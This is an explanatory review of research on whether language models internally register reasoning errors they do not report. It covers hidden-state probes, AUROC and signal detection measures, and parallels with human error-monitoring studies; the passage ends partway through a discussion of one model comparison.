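# Do Language Models Register Their Own Errors Without Reporting Them?

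## What it means for a model to register an error

A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large ones. These programs often state mistakes in the same assured tone as correct answers. In an illustration from Lu (2026), *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, a model asked for 14 × 14 gets 197 instead of 196 and moves on. When a researcher asks whether the answer is correct, the model assigns a probability of 0.86 to "Yes". Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) measured a similar pattern in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had language models solve mathematics problems and rate their confidence out of five, and the average rating was 4.87 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

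Yuan and colleagues also applied a simple classifier to the numbers a model computed while it worked. The classifier distinguished wrong solutions from right ones far better than the model's stated confidence did. Researchers disagree about what such a result means. The model may in some sense have registered the error and failed to report it, or the researchers may have extracted something that was never available to the model. To decide, one has to know what the numbers are and how the classifier uses them.

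### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Some researchers always take the most probable token (greedy decoding), while others sample, so the same question can yield different answers on different runs. The full text of one attempt, including any written reasoning, is called a trace.

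The loop never deletes a token, although a model can write a correction later. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) shows how this alone can lead to a falsehood. "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible beginning, because Pluto used to be the smallest planet. Once the model has written those words, few true continuations remain, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, when it is one of the largest. A model can therefore write a false sentence even when it has learned facts in training that contradict it.

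A language model passes text through a stack of layers to compute next-token probabilities. At each layer, and for each position in the text, it computes a list of numbers that researchers call a hidden state, or activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a trace of 500 tokens produces more than 65 million numbers. A hidden state can depend only on the text up to its position, so the state just after an answer can reflect the whole answer but not a check question that a researcher adds afterwards.

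### Probes and how researchers score them

To find out whether hidden states hold information about errors, researchers train a probe. They run the model on many problems, mark each answer right or wrong against the known solution, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, say the last token of the trace. Then they fit a logistic regression:

p(error | h) = σ(wᵀh + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, then adds up the products and the constant. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until wrong answers tend to score near 1 and right answers near 0. A penalty on large weights makes the probe less likely to memorise its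 examples. Yuan and colleagues trained their probe on 100 problems and tested it on 200 others.

Researchers supply both the probe and the labels. A successful probe shows that the model has an error signal, meaning some pattern in the hidden states that predicts errors, whatever its cause. Registering an error also requires that the signal be about that particular error and be available to the model's own processing.

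The usual score for a probe is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one. Suppose a probe gives three wrong answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right answers 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all but 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) points out that AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so it can be used to compare models that fail at different rates. It also ignores the absolute size of the scores. Dividing all five scores by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83, though the probe would now put the chance of error below 10% for every answer.

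### Asking the model instead

A probe is useful only if it beats simpler sources of the same information. The simplest is the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token it produced, summed or averaged over the answer. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the logarithms are −0.11 and −0.69 and their mean is −0.40. Values closer to zero mean the model gave its tokens higher probabilities. This is weak evidence of truth, since long sentences and rare words also lower the total, as Azaria and Mitchell note. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) add in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* that under greedy decoding the model has already chosen the option it rated most probable, so this kind of confidence, which they call first-order, gives it no reason to conclude that it erred.

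Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states in words or numbers when asked. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and offers ten labels, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). In the Gemma models that *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) examines, verbal confidence was more closely related to how committed the model was to its answer than to whether the answer was correct, so it is not necessarily an estimate of correctness.

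The yes/no check is more direct. Lu's wording is "Do you believe the answer above is correct? Answer only with Yes or No." The researcher takes either the model's reply or the probability it assigned to that word as its self-judgement. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used an earlier version with the options "True" and "False", and called the probability of "True" P(True).

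Yuan and colleagues compared these measures as detectors of wrong answers on 200 problems, using Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba. Stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.67, log-probability 0.68, P(True) 0.72 and the probe 0.95. The probe's wide lead here is one of their best cases. With the 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, its AUROC was only 0.74 on new problems.

A model that says "Yes" to its own wrong answers may be unable to tell them from right ones. Or it may tell them apart quite well and still say "Yes" unless the evidence against the answer is overwhelming. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to tasks such as hearing a faint tone, separates these possibilities. Call "Yes" to a right answer a hit and "Yes" to a wrong answer a false alarm. Then:

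d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the judge separates right from wrong, and it is 0 for a judge who cannot separate them. The criterion, c, measures the judge's leaning towards "Yes" or "No". It is 0 for a judge with no leaning and negative for one who leans towards "Yes". *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example in which a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085 have z-values of 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2.0 and c is −0.5.

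Kumaran and colleagues applied both measures to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as it checked its own answers to trivia questions. It endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. The researchers calculated a d′ of 1.67 and a c of −1.34 (the rounded percentages give slightly smaller figures). The sensitivity is respectable, corresponding to an AUROC of about 0.88 if the underlying evidence follows two normal curves of equal spread. Under the same assumption, a judge with the same d′ and no leaning toward either answer would endorse only about 20% of the wrong answers, but would also reject about 20% of the right ones. So the model endorsed about two-thirds of its errors largely because it so seldom answers "No". The sign of c depends on convention, and a researcher who counts flagging an error as the hit gets +1.34 from the same data.

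### What can be wrong, and how it can go unreported

"Error" has several meanings in this literature, and a probe that finds one kind may be useless for another. A wrong final answer is the easiest to label, but a single reasoning step can also be wrong. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace that sets out a valid approach, introduces a sign error and then develops the wrong branch. Correct traces can also contain flawed steps, and some wrong answers have no decisive step because the problem was too hard for the model from the start. In the paper's tests, no single probe located the decisive step more accurately than a rule based only on the trace's length.

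The false statement may also already be in the text when the model starts generating. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, built chains of arithmetic in which an earlier turn, written as though by the model, gave a wrong intermediate result, sometimes off by only one. Later steps carried the wrong value forward. Probes distinguished corrupted chains from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models and settings, but could not predict which corrupted chains would lead the model to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). Detecting an error that someone else planted is also somewhat different from noticing one's own, and the near-perfect AUROC measures only the detection of planted errors.

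Failing to report an error can also mean two things. An error is unmentioned if the model does not raise it unprompted, and endorsed if the model affirms it as correct when asked to check. The four instruction-tuned models that Goel and colleagues tested produced no hedging in 258 traces each, so the planted errors went unmentioned. The 197 in Lu's illustration is an endorsed error. Many errors are unmentioned but not endorsed. For example, Gemma 3 27B rejected about a third of its wrong trivia answers when asked to check them. A model may leave an error unmentioned only because it tends to answer without commentary, whereas a model that endorses an error has been asked about it directly and answered incorrectly.

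### Early work on correctness probes

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large models could often evaluate their own answers. They also trained an added output, P(IK) for "I know", to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly, but warned in a footnote that the model could be learning "how hard is this question in general?" In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify sentences as true or false from a model's hidden activations. They used 6,084 sentences on six topics, training on five topics at a time and testing on the sixth. The network classified 71% to 83% of sentences correctly, depending on the model, while prompting a model for a verdict did little better than chance. However, the researchers had written most of the sentences themselves from published tables. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad,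 Toker and colleagues studied answers that models had generated themselves, using four models and ten datasets. They found that a model may encode the right answer while giving a wrong one, and that error detectors fail to generalise across datasets.

Orgad and colleagues found evidence for hidden right answers by having a model answer each question 30 times and using a probe to choose among the answers. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the correct answer. Because all 30 answers were to the same question, a probe that measured only question difficulty could not have chosen among them. The signal was strongest at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one Mistral model on trivia questions, moving the probe from the last token to the answer tokens raised its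 AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85.

The probes transferred less well across datasets. A probe trained on one dataset usually beat chance on another but rarely beat a score computed from the model's output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as two collections of factual questions. This is evidence against a single, general marker of falsehood inside these models, and Orgad and colleagues concluded that the models encode several distinct notions of truth.

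### Four questions that divide the views

A signal that predicts errors may reflect the difficulty of the question rather than the error itself. Models fail more often on hard questions, so a score that reflects only difficulty will predict errors. Suppose a model gets one question right in 90 of 100 attempts and another in 10 of 100. A score that only identifies the question reaches an AUROC of 0.90 over the 200 attempts. Within either question, its AUROC is exactly 0.5, because all attempts at a question get the same value. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows that this holds for every score of this type. Only a within-question comparison, which compares right and wrong attempts at the same question, can rule out difficulty.

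For an error to be registered but unreported, the signal must contradict the model's output. A probe trained to find correct answers may instead have learned to find answers that the model judges correct, since the two usually coincide. Lu argues that this happens often. Such a probe would rate 197 as correct, and the model would have no hidden knowledge of the error.

A probe is separate from the model, so its success doesn't show whether the model itself uses the pattern the probe detects. To test this, researchers alter hidden states and observe how the output changes, and their findings so far conflict. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the signal to improve answers, without real success, and call the signal diagnostic rather than causal. Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the answer information in a model, then restored its error detection by putting back the hidden state from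 just after the answer.

A model's hidden states could contain information that predicts its errors without representing them as errors. A teacher may be able to predict a pupil's mistakes because the pupil's handwriting gets worse on the sums they get wrong, but the handwriting is not the pupil's judgement that a sum is wrong. Hidden states could similarly reflect an unusual number, or two candidate answers that are almost tied, without anything in the model representing the answer as false. Psychologists face a version of this problem when people's brains respond to errors that those people do not report.

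## Human errors that are detected but not reported

Psychologists study unreported errors mainly with fast, simple tasks. In a flanker task, for example, a row of arrows or letters appears on a screen, and the participant presses the key that matches the middle one while ignoring its neighbours. People rarely get this wrong when they have time, but under time pressure they make a steady number of errors and never report some of them.

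In *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, Shalgi and Deouell (2013) use "slip" for an error made by someone who has the information needed for the right response, such as mistyping a familiar word, and "mistake" for an error made by someone who lacks that information, such as wrongly guessing the spelling of an unknown word. They discuss error detection only for slips, because someone who lacked the information when answering still lacks it when checking. Language models make both kinds of error. A model that writes 197 for 14 × 14 but gets 196 on most other attempts has slipped. A model that never learned a fact has nothing to compare its answer with, although its hidden states may still show that it is guessing.

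### The early and late brain responses

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages with electrodes on the scalp. Single trials are noisy, so researchers line up many trials at the moment of the key press and average them. After a wrong response, the averaged voltage over the front and middle of the head dips, reaching its lowest point within 50 to 100 milliseconds. This dip is called the error-related negativity (ERN), and correct responses produce a smaller one. A slower positive wave, the error positivity (Pe), follows about 200 to 500 milliseconds after the error and is strongest further back on the head.

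The ERN begins at about the time of the key press, too early to depend on seeing or feeling the result. Shalgi and Deouell describe three explanations of it. It may reflect a mismatch between the response a person intended and the one they made. It may be a learning signal that marks an outcome as worse than expected. Or it may reflect conflict between two responses, because the person keeps processing the stimulus after pressing the key and the right response becomes active too. If the conflict explanation is correct, the ERN can predict errors without anything in the brain representing the response as wrong. Similarly, a probe could predict a language model's errors by detecting competition between possible answers, even if nothing in the model represents its answer as wrong.

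The Pe is more closely connected with what people report. In *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?*, Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013) describe an experiment by Murphy and colleagues in which participants pressed a second button as soon as they noticed an error. The size and timing of the Pe were more closely related to this second press than to the error itself, and the researchers could use the Pe to predict the press well before it came.

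In *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, Kirschner, Humann and colleagues (2020) used a method similar to training a probe on a language model. Participants judged whether numbers were above or below 55, pressed a separate key for certain target numbers, and indicated after every response whether they thought it was right. Using only the trials with errors, the researchers trained a classifier on voltages from the whole scalp to predict which errors the person would report. It was correct 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did best about 260 milliseconds after the error, during the Pe. Most probes on language models differ from this classifier in that they predict whether an answer is wrong, not whether the error will be reported.

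### The dispute over unnoticed errors

In 2001 Nieuwenhuis and colleagues compared the ERN and the Pe after noticed and unnoticed errors. They used an antisaccade task, in which a mark appears on one side of the screen and the participant has to look towards the other side. Sometimes the eyes go to the mark first, and people often correct these glances immediately without noticing them. The ERN was as large after unnoticed glances as after noticed ones, while the Pe appeared only after noticed ones. This suggested that the brain could detect an error without the person becoming aware of it.

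Shalgi and Deouell count eleven studies, including two from their own group, that replicated the finding that the error-related negativity (ERN) does not differ between noticed and unnoticed errors. Two brain-imaging studies likewise found no difference in the activity of the anterior cingulate cortex, the region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes where the ERN probably originates. But six other EEG studies found a larger ERN after noticed errors.

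In a 2012 review of thirteen studies, Wessel tried to explain why their results disagreed. Neither the use of blurred or masked stimuli nor whether participants corrected their errors explained it. Wessel suggested that some of the studies were too small. Dhar, Wiersema and Pourtois (2011), for instance, tested fourteen adults in *Cascade of Neural Events Leading from Error Commission to Subsequent Awareness*. If the true difference between noticed and unnoticed errors is half a standard deviation, a study of that size has about a 40% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, compared with about 95% for a study of 56 participants.

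Orr and Hester pooled brain-imaging data from 56 participants across three studies and found significantly more activity in the upper part of the anterior cingulate cortex after noticed errors than after unnoticed ones. Hester's group had found no difference in an earlier, smaller study, whose participants were included in the pool.

Shalgi and Deouell doubt that small samples explain the whole disagreement. Only five of the studies without a significant difference showed even a trend towards a larger ERN after noticed errors, and one showed the opposite. More importantly, most of these studies also found that unnoticed errors produced a larger dip than correct responses did. A small sample can hide a real difference between noticed and unnoticed errors, but it does not explain why unnoticed errors repeatedly differed from correct responses.

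### The threshold for reporting an error

Shalgi and Deouell propose instead that people faintly noticed many of their "unnoticed" errors. People report an error only when their suspicion passes some threshold, or criterion, and those with a high threshold leave many suspicions unreported.

Suppose that the evidence of an error varies from trial to trial, averaging 0 for correct responses and 2 for errors, each with a standard deviation of 1. A person who reports an error only when the evidence exceeds 2.5 will leave 69% of errors unreported. The evidence on those trials averages about 1.5, far above the average for correct responses. A researcher who averaged those trials would see what looks like a clear error signal without awareness, even if the person vaguely suspected an error on many of them. Lowering the threshold to 1 would leave only 16% of errors unreported, with evidence averaging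 about 0.5, but the person's sensitivity, d′, would still be 2.

Language models raise the same problem. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, endorsed about two-thirds of its wrong trivia answers, largely because it seldom answered "No". A probe that finds a signal in those errors may be detecting the same evidence that the model uses in its yes/no judgement, but which was too weak to make it answer "No".

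To get around the threshold, Shalgi and Deouell had participants judge whether each of their responses in a fast choice task was right, then bet money on that judgement. A high bet on "right" after an error meant that the person had confidently missed the error. On these trials the ERN was no larger than on correct responses that people were equally confident about. It was large when people reported an error and bet heavily on the report, and intermediate when they bet little, whether or not they had responded correctly. If the ERN were independent of awareness, it would have been as large on confidently missed errors as on confidently reported ones. Shalgi and Deouell conclude that there is no clear EEG evidence for unconscious error processing.

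The ERN may also be missing because the person misread the stimulus and so didn't know the right response. In that case, nothing would generate an ERN, and the person would have no reason for doubt. *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* (Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues, 2015) makes this argument about studies with masked or blurred stimuli. It applies less well to the betting study, which used clearly visible objects, but a lapse of attention could have the same effect.

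An experiment by Steinhauser and Yeung only partly fits the threshold explanation. They used incentives to make people adopt either a strict threshold, reporting errors only when very sure, or a more lenient one. With the strict threshold, reported errors had a larger ERN than unreported ones, as Shalgi and Deouell would expect. But the ERN on reported errors was the same size under both thresholds. In the worked example, evidence on reported errors would average 2.3 with the lenient threshold and 3.1 with the strict one, because people using the strict threshold would report only the errors with the strongest evidence. So the ERN is probably not the quantity people compare with their threshold, or at least not all of it.

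### Awareness without the early response

If reports depended on the ERN, people could not report errors that did not produce one. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error-Related Negativity*. Their participants saw a row of seven letters and pressed one of three keys according to the middle letter. The six outer letters were identical and always belonged to a different key from the middle letter. Participants knew that pressing the key for the outer letters was always an error.

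In a third of the trials, a meaningless shape replaced the middle letter from the start, so there was no target. Participants who pressed the key for the outer letters on these trials could work out that they were wrong, but not which of the other two keys was right. The main theories of the ERN assume that the brain represents the right response in some way, which it could not do on these trials. After every response, participants indicated whether they thought it was correct, thought it was an error, or were unsure.

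When the target was not visible, the 21 people analyzed reported 82% of the errors in which they had pressed the key for the outer letters, compared with 84% when it was visible. When they had guessed one of the other two keys, they answered "unsure" 93% of the time. The detected errors without a visible target showed no measurable ERN, differing from correct responses by −0.08 microvolts, compared with −1.25 for the same kind of error with a visible target. The Pe was nearly unchanged, at 2.43 microvolts without a visible target and 2.75 with one.

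The experiment has some weaknesses. Dumsky and colleagues excluded 12 of their 33 participants, who had reported fewer than 40% of the errors without a visible target, so the result shows only what some people can do. The trials without a target had no correct responses to serve as a baseline, so the researchers used correct responses from trials in which the target was visible for 133 milliseconds. When they used trials with a 250-millisecond target instead, a small but significant negativity of −0.55 microvolts appeared. The direct test of whether the ERN and Pe responded differently to the target's visibility narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054).

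Evidence from brain injury supports the same conclusion. Maier and colleagues studied seven men with damage to the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex. In these patients the ERN barely distinguished wrong responses from right ones, with a difference of −1.8 microvolts, compared with −9.6 in healthy men and −10.6 in men with damage elsewhere in the brain. Yet when asked to say "correct" or "wrong" after each response, the patients were as accurate as the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect discrimination, they scored 0.98, against 0.99 for the healthy men and 0.98 for the other patients. Unlike the others, they did not become more accurate on the trial after an error.

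People can therefore report errors using something other than the earliest signal. Dumsky and colleagues suggest that their participants inferred the error from the rule about the outer letters, perhaps helped by bodily changes such as a slower heartbeat. A language model that answers "No" when asked whether its answer is correct may likewise have worked through the problem again, without using the pattern a probe detects in the earlier text.

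### Typists whose fingers and reports disagree

In studies of the ERN, the only sign of an unreported error is a voltage, but a 2010 typing experiment by Logan and Crump found a sign in behaviour. Typing is useful for studying errors because people type quickly and make many mistakes. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* (2022) puts the error rate for typing at about 10% to 15%, compared with less than 1% for speech.

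Logan and Crump had skilled typists type words while a computer controlled what appeared on the screen. The computer sometimes corrected a typist's error and sometimes inserted an error into a correctly typed word. When asked to report their errors, the typists went by the screen, taking credit for the corrected words and blame for the inserted errors. But their typing slowed down after real errors, including those the computer had corrected, and not after inserted ones.

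Logan and Crump explain this with two control processes. According to *Typing expertise in a large student population*, their account has an outer loop that retrieves the words to be typed and an inner loop that strikes the keys automatically. The inner loop slows the fingers after a wrong keystroke, but the typist's reports depend on the outer loop, which monitors the screen. Relying on the screen is normally sensible because, as *Errors in Imagined and Executed Typing* notes, it usually shows for certain what a keystroke produced.

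Skilled typing is the clearest human case of a person accepting an error as correct while another part of their behaviour responds to it, but it may not be typical. In the number task that Kirschner and colleagues used, 63 people failed to report 42% of their errors. They slowed down by about 12 milliseconds after errors they had reported, but did not slow measurably after unreported ones. *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* (2012) describes the same pattern in earlier work, where people slowed only after errors they noticed. Typing may be different because it is so automatic that the fingers can adjust without the typist's attention. Researchers therefore need to test, for each task, whether an unreported signal changes behaviour.

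A language model asked whether its answer is correct is in a position partly like the typist's. The answer is in its input as text, whether the model or someone else wrote it. If the model judges its own answer by how that text reads, it could miss an error that left traces in its hidden states while it was computing the answer.

### Doubt in people who reason badly

The errors language models make in written reasoning are more like errors of judgement than wrong key presses. Psychologists have studied such errors with problems like this one, reproduced in *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2023): A study tested 1,000 people, 995 nurses and 5 doctors. Jake was picked at random from this group. He is 34, lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb, speaks well, follows politics and puts a lot of time into his career. Is he more likely to be a nurse or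 a doctor?

Most people say "doctor." Suppose the description fits half of all doctors but only one nurse in twenty. Then it fits 2.5 of the 5 doctors and 49.75 of the 995 nurses, so the chance that Jake is a doctor is 2.5/52.25, or about 5%. "Doctor" would be the better answer only if the description fit doctors more than 199 times as often as nurses. Psychologists call the group sizes base rates, and they call the error of ignoring them base-rate neglect.

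De Neys and Glumicic asked people to think aloud while they solved problems of this type. Someone who sensed the difficulty might have said that Jake sounded like a doctor even though there were far more nurses. People who gave the stereotyped answer hardly ever mentioned the group sizes, so their spoken reasoning showed no sign that they had noticed a problem.

A later brain-imaging study by De Neys and colleagues suggested that people had detected the conflict. The anterior cingulate cortex was more active during these conflict problems than during control versions, in which the researchers swapped the two group sizes so that the numbers and the description favoured the same answer. However, this activity might be a by-product that did not influence what people thought.

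In *Biased but in Doubt*, De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011) gave 247 students six problems, half of them conflict problems and half control versions, and asked after each one how confident they were, from 0% to 100%. The students solved 20% of the conflict problems and 95% of the control problems. Their confidence was about 10 points lower on the conflict problems, and the drop was the same when the researchers counted only wrong answers. It also appeared on the first problem each student answered, so practice does not explain it. A second experiment with 147 students and a different reasoning error produced a similar drop. The drop was only 4 points among 13-year-olds, compared with 10 among 16-year-olds. De Neys and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability to detect such conflicts develops during adolescence.

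These students endorsed the error without mentioning it, but they reported somewhat less than full confidence once they had a scale to rate it on. Think-aloud records alone would have suggested that they had noticed nothing. Similarly, a model's failure to mention an error in its written reasoning is weak evidence that it did not register the error. A confidence rating or the probability of "Yes" may reveal doubt that the text does not express.

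It is less clear what the doubt was about. The students may have sensed that their answer was wrong, or only that the problem suggested two conflicting answers. On the opening problem, students who solved a conflict version correctly were about as confident as those given a control version, so the doubt seemed to come from answering wrongly rather than from the conflict. But De Neys and colleagues caution that few students solved the conflict problems, and those who did may have found them easy. The brain-imaging study suggests instead that people were sensing the conflict. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex rose just as much when people solved a conflict problem correctly as when they got it wrong, so it could have distinguished conflict problems from easier ones, but not right answers to conflict problems from wrong ones.

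Yang and colleagues' own experiment used less extreme group sizes, such as 700 nurses and 300 writers, with a person described as creative. Participants chose the stereotyped answer in about 90% of conflict problems. They were less confident in it than in their answers to control problems (78% against 87%) and took longer to give it (5.0 seconds against 3.6). But in this example, "writer" is the better answer if creativity is more than 2.3 times as common among writers as among nurses, which is quite plausible. If so, the participants were doubting a correct answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the correct answer is debatable, and say they are concerned with whether people detect the conflict.

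Kosourikhina and Handley (2025) take this criticism further in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*. They tested 94 students on four types of syllogisms, short arguments that people should accept only if the conclusion follows from the premises. "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers" is invalid, because other things need water, but its conclusion is true. If people have an intuitive sense of logic, their confidence should fall whenever logic and belief disagree.

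| Type of argument | Logic and belief | Correct answers | Mean confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | Agree | 82% | 76 |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | Conflict | 56% | 69 |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | Agree | 51% | 66 |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | Conflict | 28% | 72 |

Conflict lowered confidence for valid arguments, as expected, but raised it for invalid ones, even though students got 72% of those conflict problems wrong. The same reversal appeared for wrong answers in a second experiment.

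The researchers explain the reversal with a separate test, in which students had seven seconds to judge each argument about made-up words. They accepted 73% of the valid arguments and 66% of the invalid ones, so the invalid forms seemed nearly as valid at first sight. This may be because the same terms recur in the premises and the conclusion. People then have no reason to doubt an invalid argument with a true conclusion, since it seems both valid and believable. When the conclusion is false, their mistaken impression that the argument is valid conflicts with their correct belief that the conclusion is false. On this account, people become less confident when two quick impressions disagree, whether or not either impression is logically sound.

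Kosourikhina and Handley did not test base-rate problems. In the nurse and doctor problem, the group sizes could easily give people a quick impression that happens to favour the right answer. The drop in confidence that De Neys and colleagues found would still be real, but the syllogism results undermine the inference that it shows people detected an error. A model's hidden states could likewise reflect two competing answers. This signal could predict errors well on problems where another answer usually competes strongly with the wrong one, but it would fail on problems where no other answer does.

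### Controls for studies of unreported errors

The first control is a graded report. Kirschner and colleagues required a judgement after every response, because a button pressed only for noticed errors can discourage reporting and leave faintly noticed errors in the "unaware" group. Betting or a confidence scale also separates errors that a person missed entirely from those the person half suspected. With a language model, researchers can use the probability of "Yes" instead of the bare answer. They can then test whether a probe still distinguishes wrong answers that the model endorsed with high probability from right answers that it endorsed equally strongly.

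The conditions must also match in everything except the error. De Neys and colleagues used each personality description in a conflict problem for half of the participants and in a control problem for the other half. Their patients' slower responses might have explained the weaker ERN, so Maier and colleagues paired the patients' trials with trials of nearly the same speed from the men with damage elsewhere, and the difference between the groups remained. Studies of language models need to match answer length and question wording in a similar way, because a probe can exploit either.

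A separate measure of behaviour shows whether the signal affects anything besides the report. Logan and Crump measured typing speed, and Maier and colleagues measured accuracy on the next trial. A language model performs roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so it has no direct equivalent of hesitation. Researchers can instead look at whether, when the signal is strong, the model rechecks a step, changes its answer on a second attempt or writes a longer solution.

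Finally, the signal has to separate right from wrong responses to the same problem, or it may only measure difficulty. Fast tasks make this comparison easy because the same few stimuli appear hundreds of times. Maier and colleagues, for example, measured the ERN only on trials in which the outer arrows pointed the opposite way from the middle one. Researchers can rarely make this comparison in reasoning experiments, because a person who has seen the nurse and doctor problem will remember it. A language model can start each attempt with no memory of the last, so it is easy to compare its right and wrong answers to the same question.

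## The case that models notice errors they do not mention

The most direct reading of the probe results is that language models notice many of their errors and continue without mentioning them. Yuan and colleagues take this view, writing that models "internally detect their own reasoning errors but outwardly express confidence in them". Goel and colleagues describe a similar pattern as "knowing but not saying".

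The strongest form of the argument combines several findings. Hidden states differ between right and wrong answers even where the wording seems not to. Probes can detect kinds of error absent from their training data, so they seem to respond to error in general. Some hidden states contain the right result while the model writes a wrong one. Models also sometimes correct an error without mentioning it, which suggests that they registered it.

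### Wrong solutions that read like right ones

Yuan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B solve competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 collection in numbered steps, and saved the hidden state at the last token of each solution. They used cross-validation to choose among the model's 36 layers, training their probe on four-fifths of the 100 training problems and testing it on the remaining fifth, five times over. Layer 27 did best. On new problems, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95. The next-best method was self-consistency, which has the model solve each problem five times and measures how well the answers agree. It reached 0.823.

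The researchers then used only the hidden state from the first step and obtained 0.787, while a classifier given only the text of that step reached 0.590. Right and wrong solutions did not differ significantly in length or in the density of numbers, and at most 1% contained any hedging. Of the wrong solutions, 65% had both a stated confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 and a probe score above 0.5.

In one of their examples, the model had to work out how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. It correctly calculated 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 and answered 7,800. It rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe gave the solution an error score of 0.932.

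The example also shows why the text classifier was a weak baseline. Anyone who knows that a week has seven days can see the mistake in the text, but the classifier used only word counts, with more weight on rarer words, so it could not detect that 30 is the wrong number of days. Its low score shows that right and wrong first steps use much the same words. A competent reader might still have found the errors, so a second language model asked to judge each step would have been a fairer baseline.

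The first-step result is also imprecise. It comes from 89 solutions, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval (0.634 to 0.840) is barely above the text classifier's 0.590. On the same 89 solutions, the probe on the complete trace scored only 0.800, well below the headline figure. Yuan and colleagues give the text classifier's score for 200 solutions, so the probe and the classifier may not have been tested on the same solutions.

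Even a precise first-step result would be hard to interpret. The first step of the cow problem is correct, so a high error score there could only be a prediction of a later error. The problem's difficulty could produce that prediction. Yuan and colleagues checked for this by comparing solutions to the same problem, and the results varied between models. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that early hidden states add little predictive value across questions once the baseline includes difficulty, though they still separate two answers to the same question.

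In Qwen2.5-7B, the error signal developed more as one would expect if the model registered errors as they occurred. The gap between the average scores of wrong and right solutions grew from 0.11 at the first step to 0.38 later on. In the 3B model the gap was widest at the first step. But the probe's overall performance was poor at 7B, and it varied widely across the nine models:

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC in cross-validation (100 problems) | AUROC on 200 new problems |
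|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.956 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | not given |

Five of the nine models exceed 0.9 in cross-validation. Those scores may be too high because the researchers picked the layer that maximised them. The 1.5B model's score fell from 0.918 to 0.724 on new problems, and of the five models with results on new problems, only the 3B model stays above 0.9. The DeepSeek model, which learned from the outputs of a model trained to reason at length, still scores a respectable 0.852.

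Among the six Qwen2.5 models, the probe did best on the four that solved the fewest problems. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the 7B and 14B models make fewer errors, and that these are less systematic and so harder to separate from correct work. Another possibility is that many solutions were cut off at the 512-token limit the researchers list for the written reasoning. That could explain why the 72B model solved only 33% of the problems when the 3B model solved 53%. Solutions that were cut off would have counted as wrong, and a probe at the last token could have identified them simply because they were unfinished.

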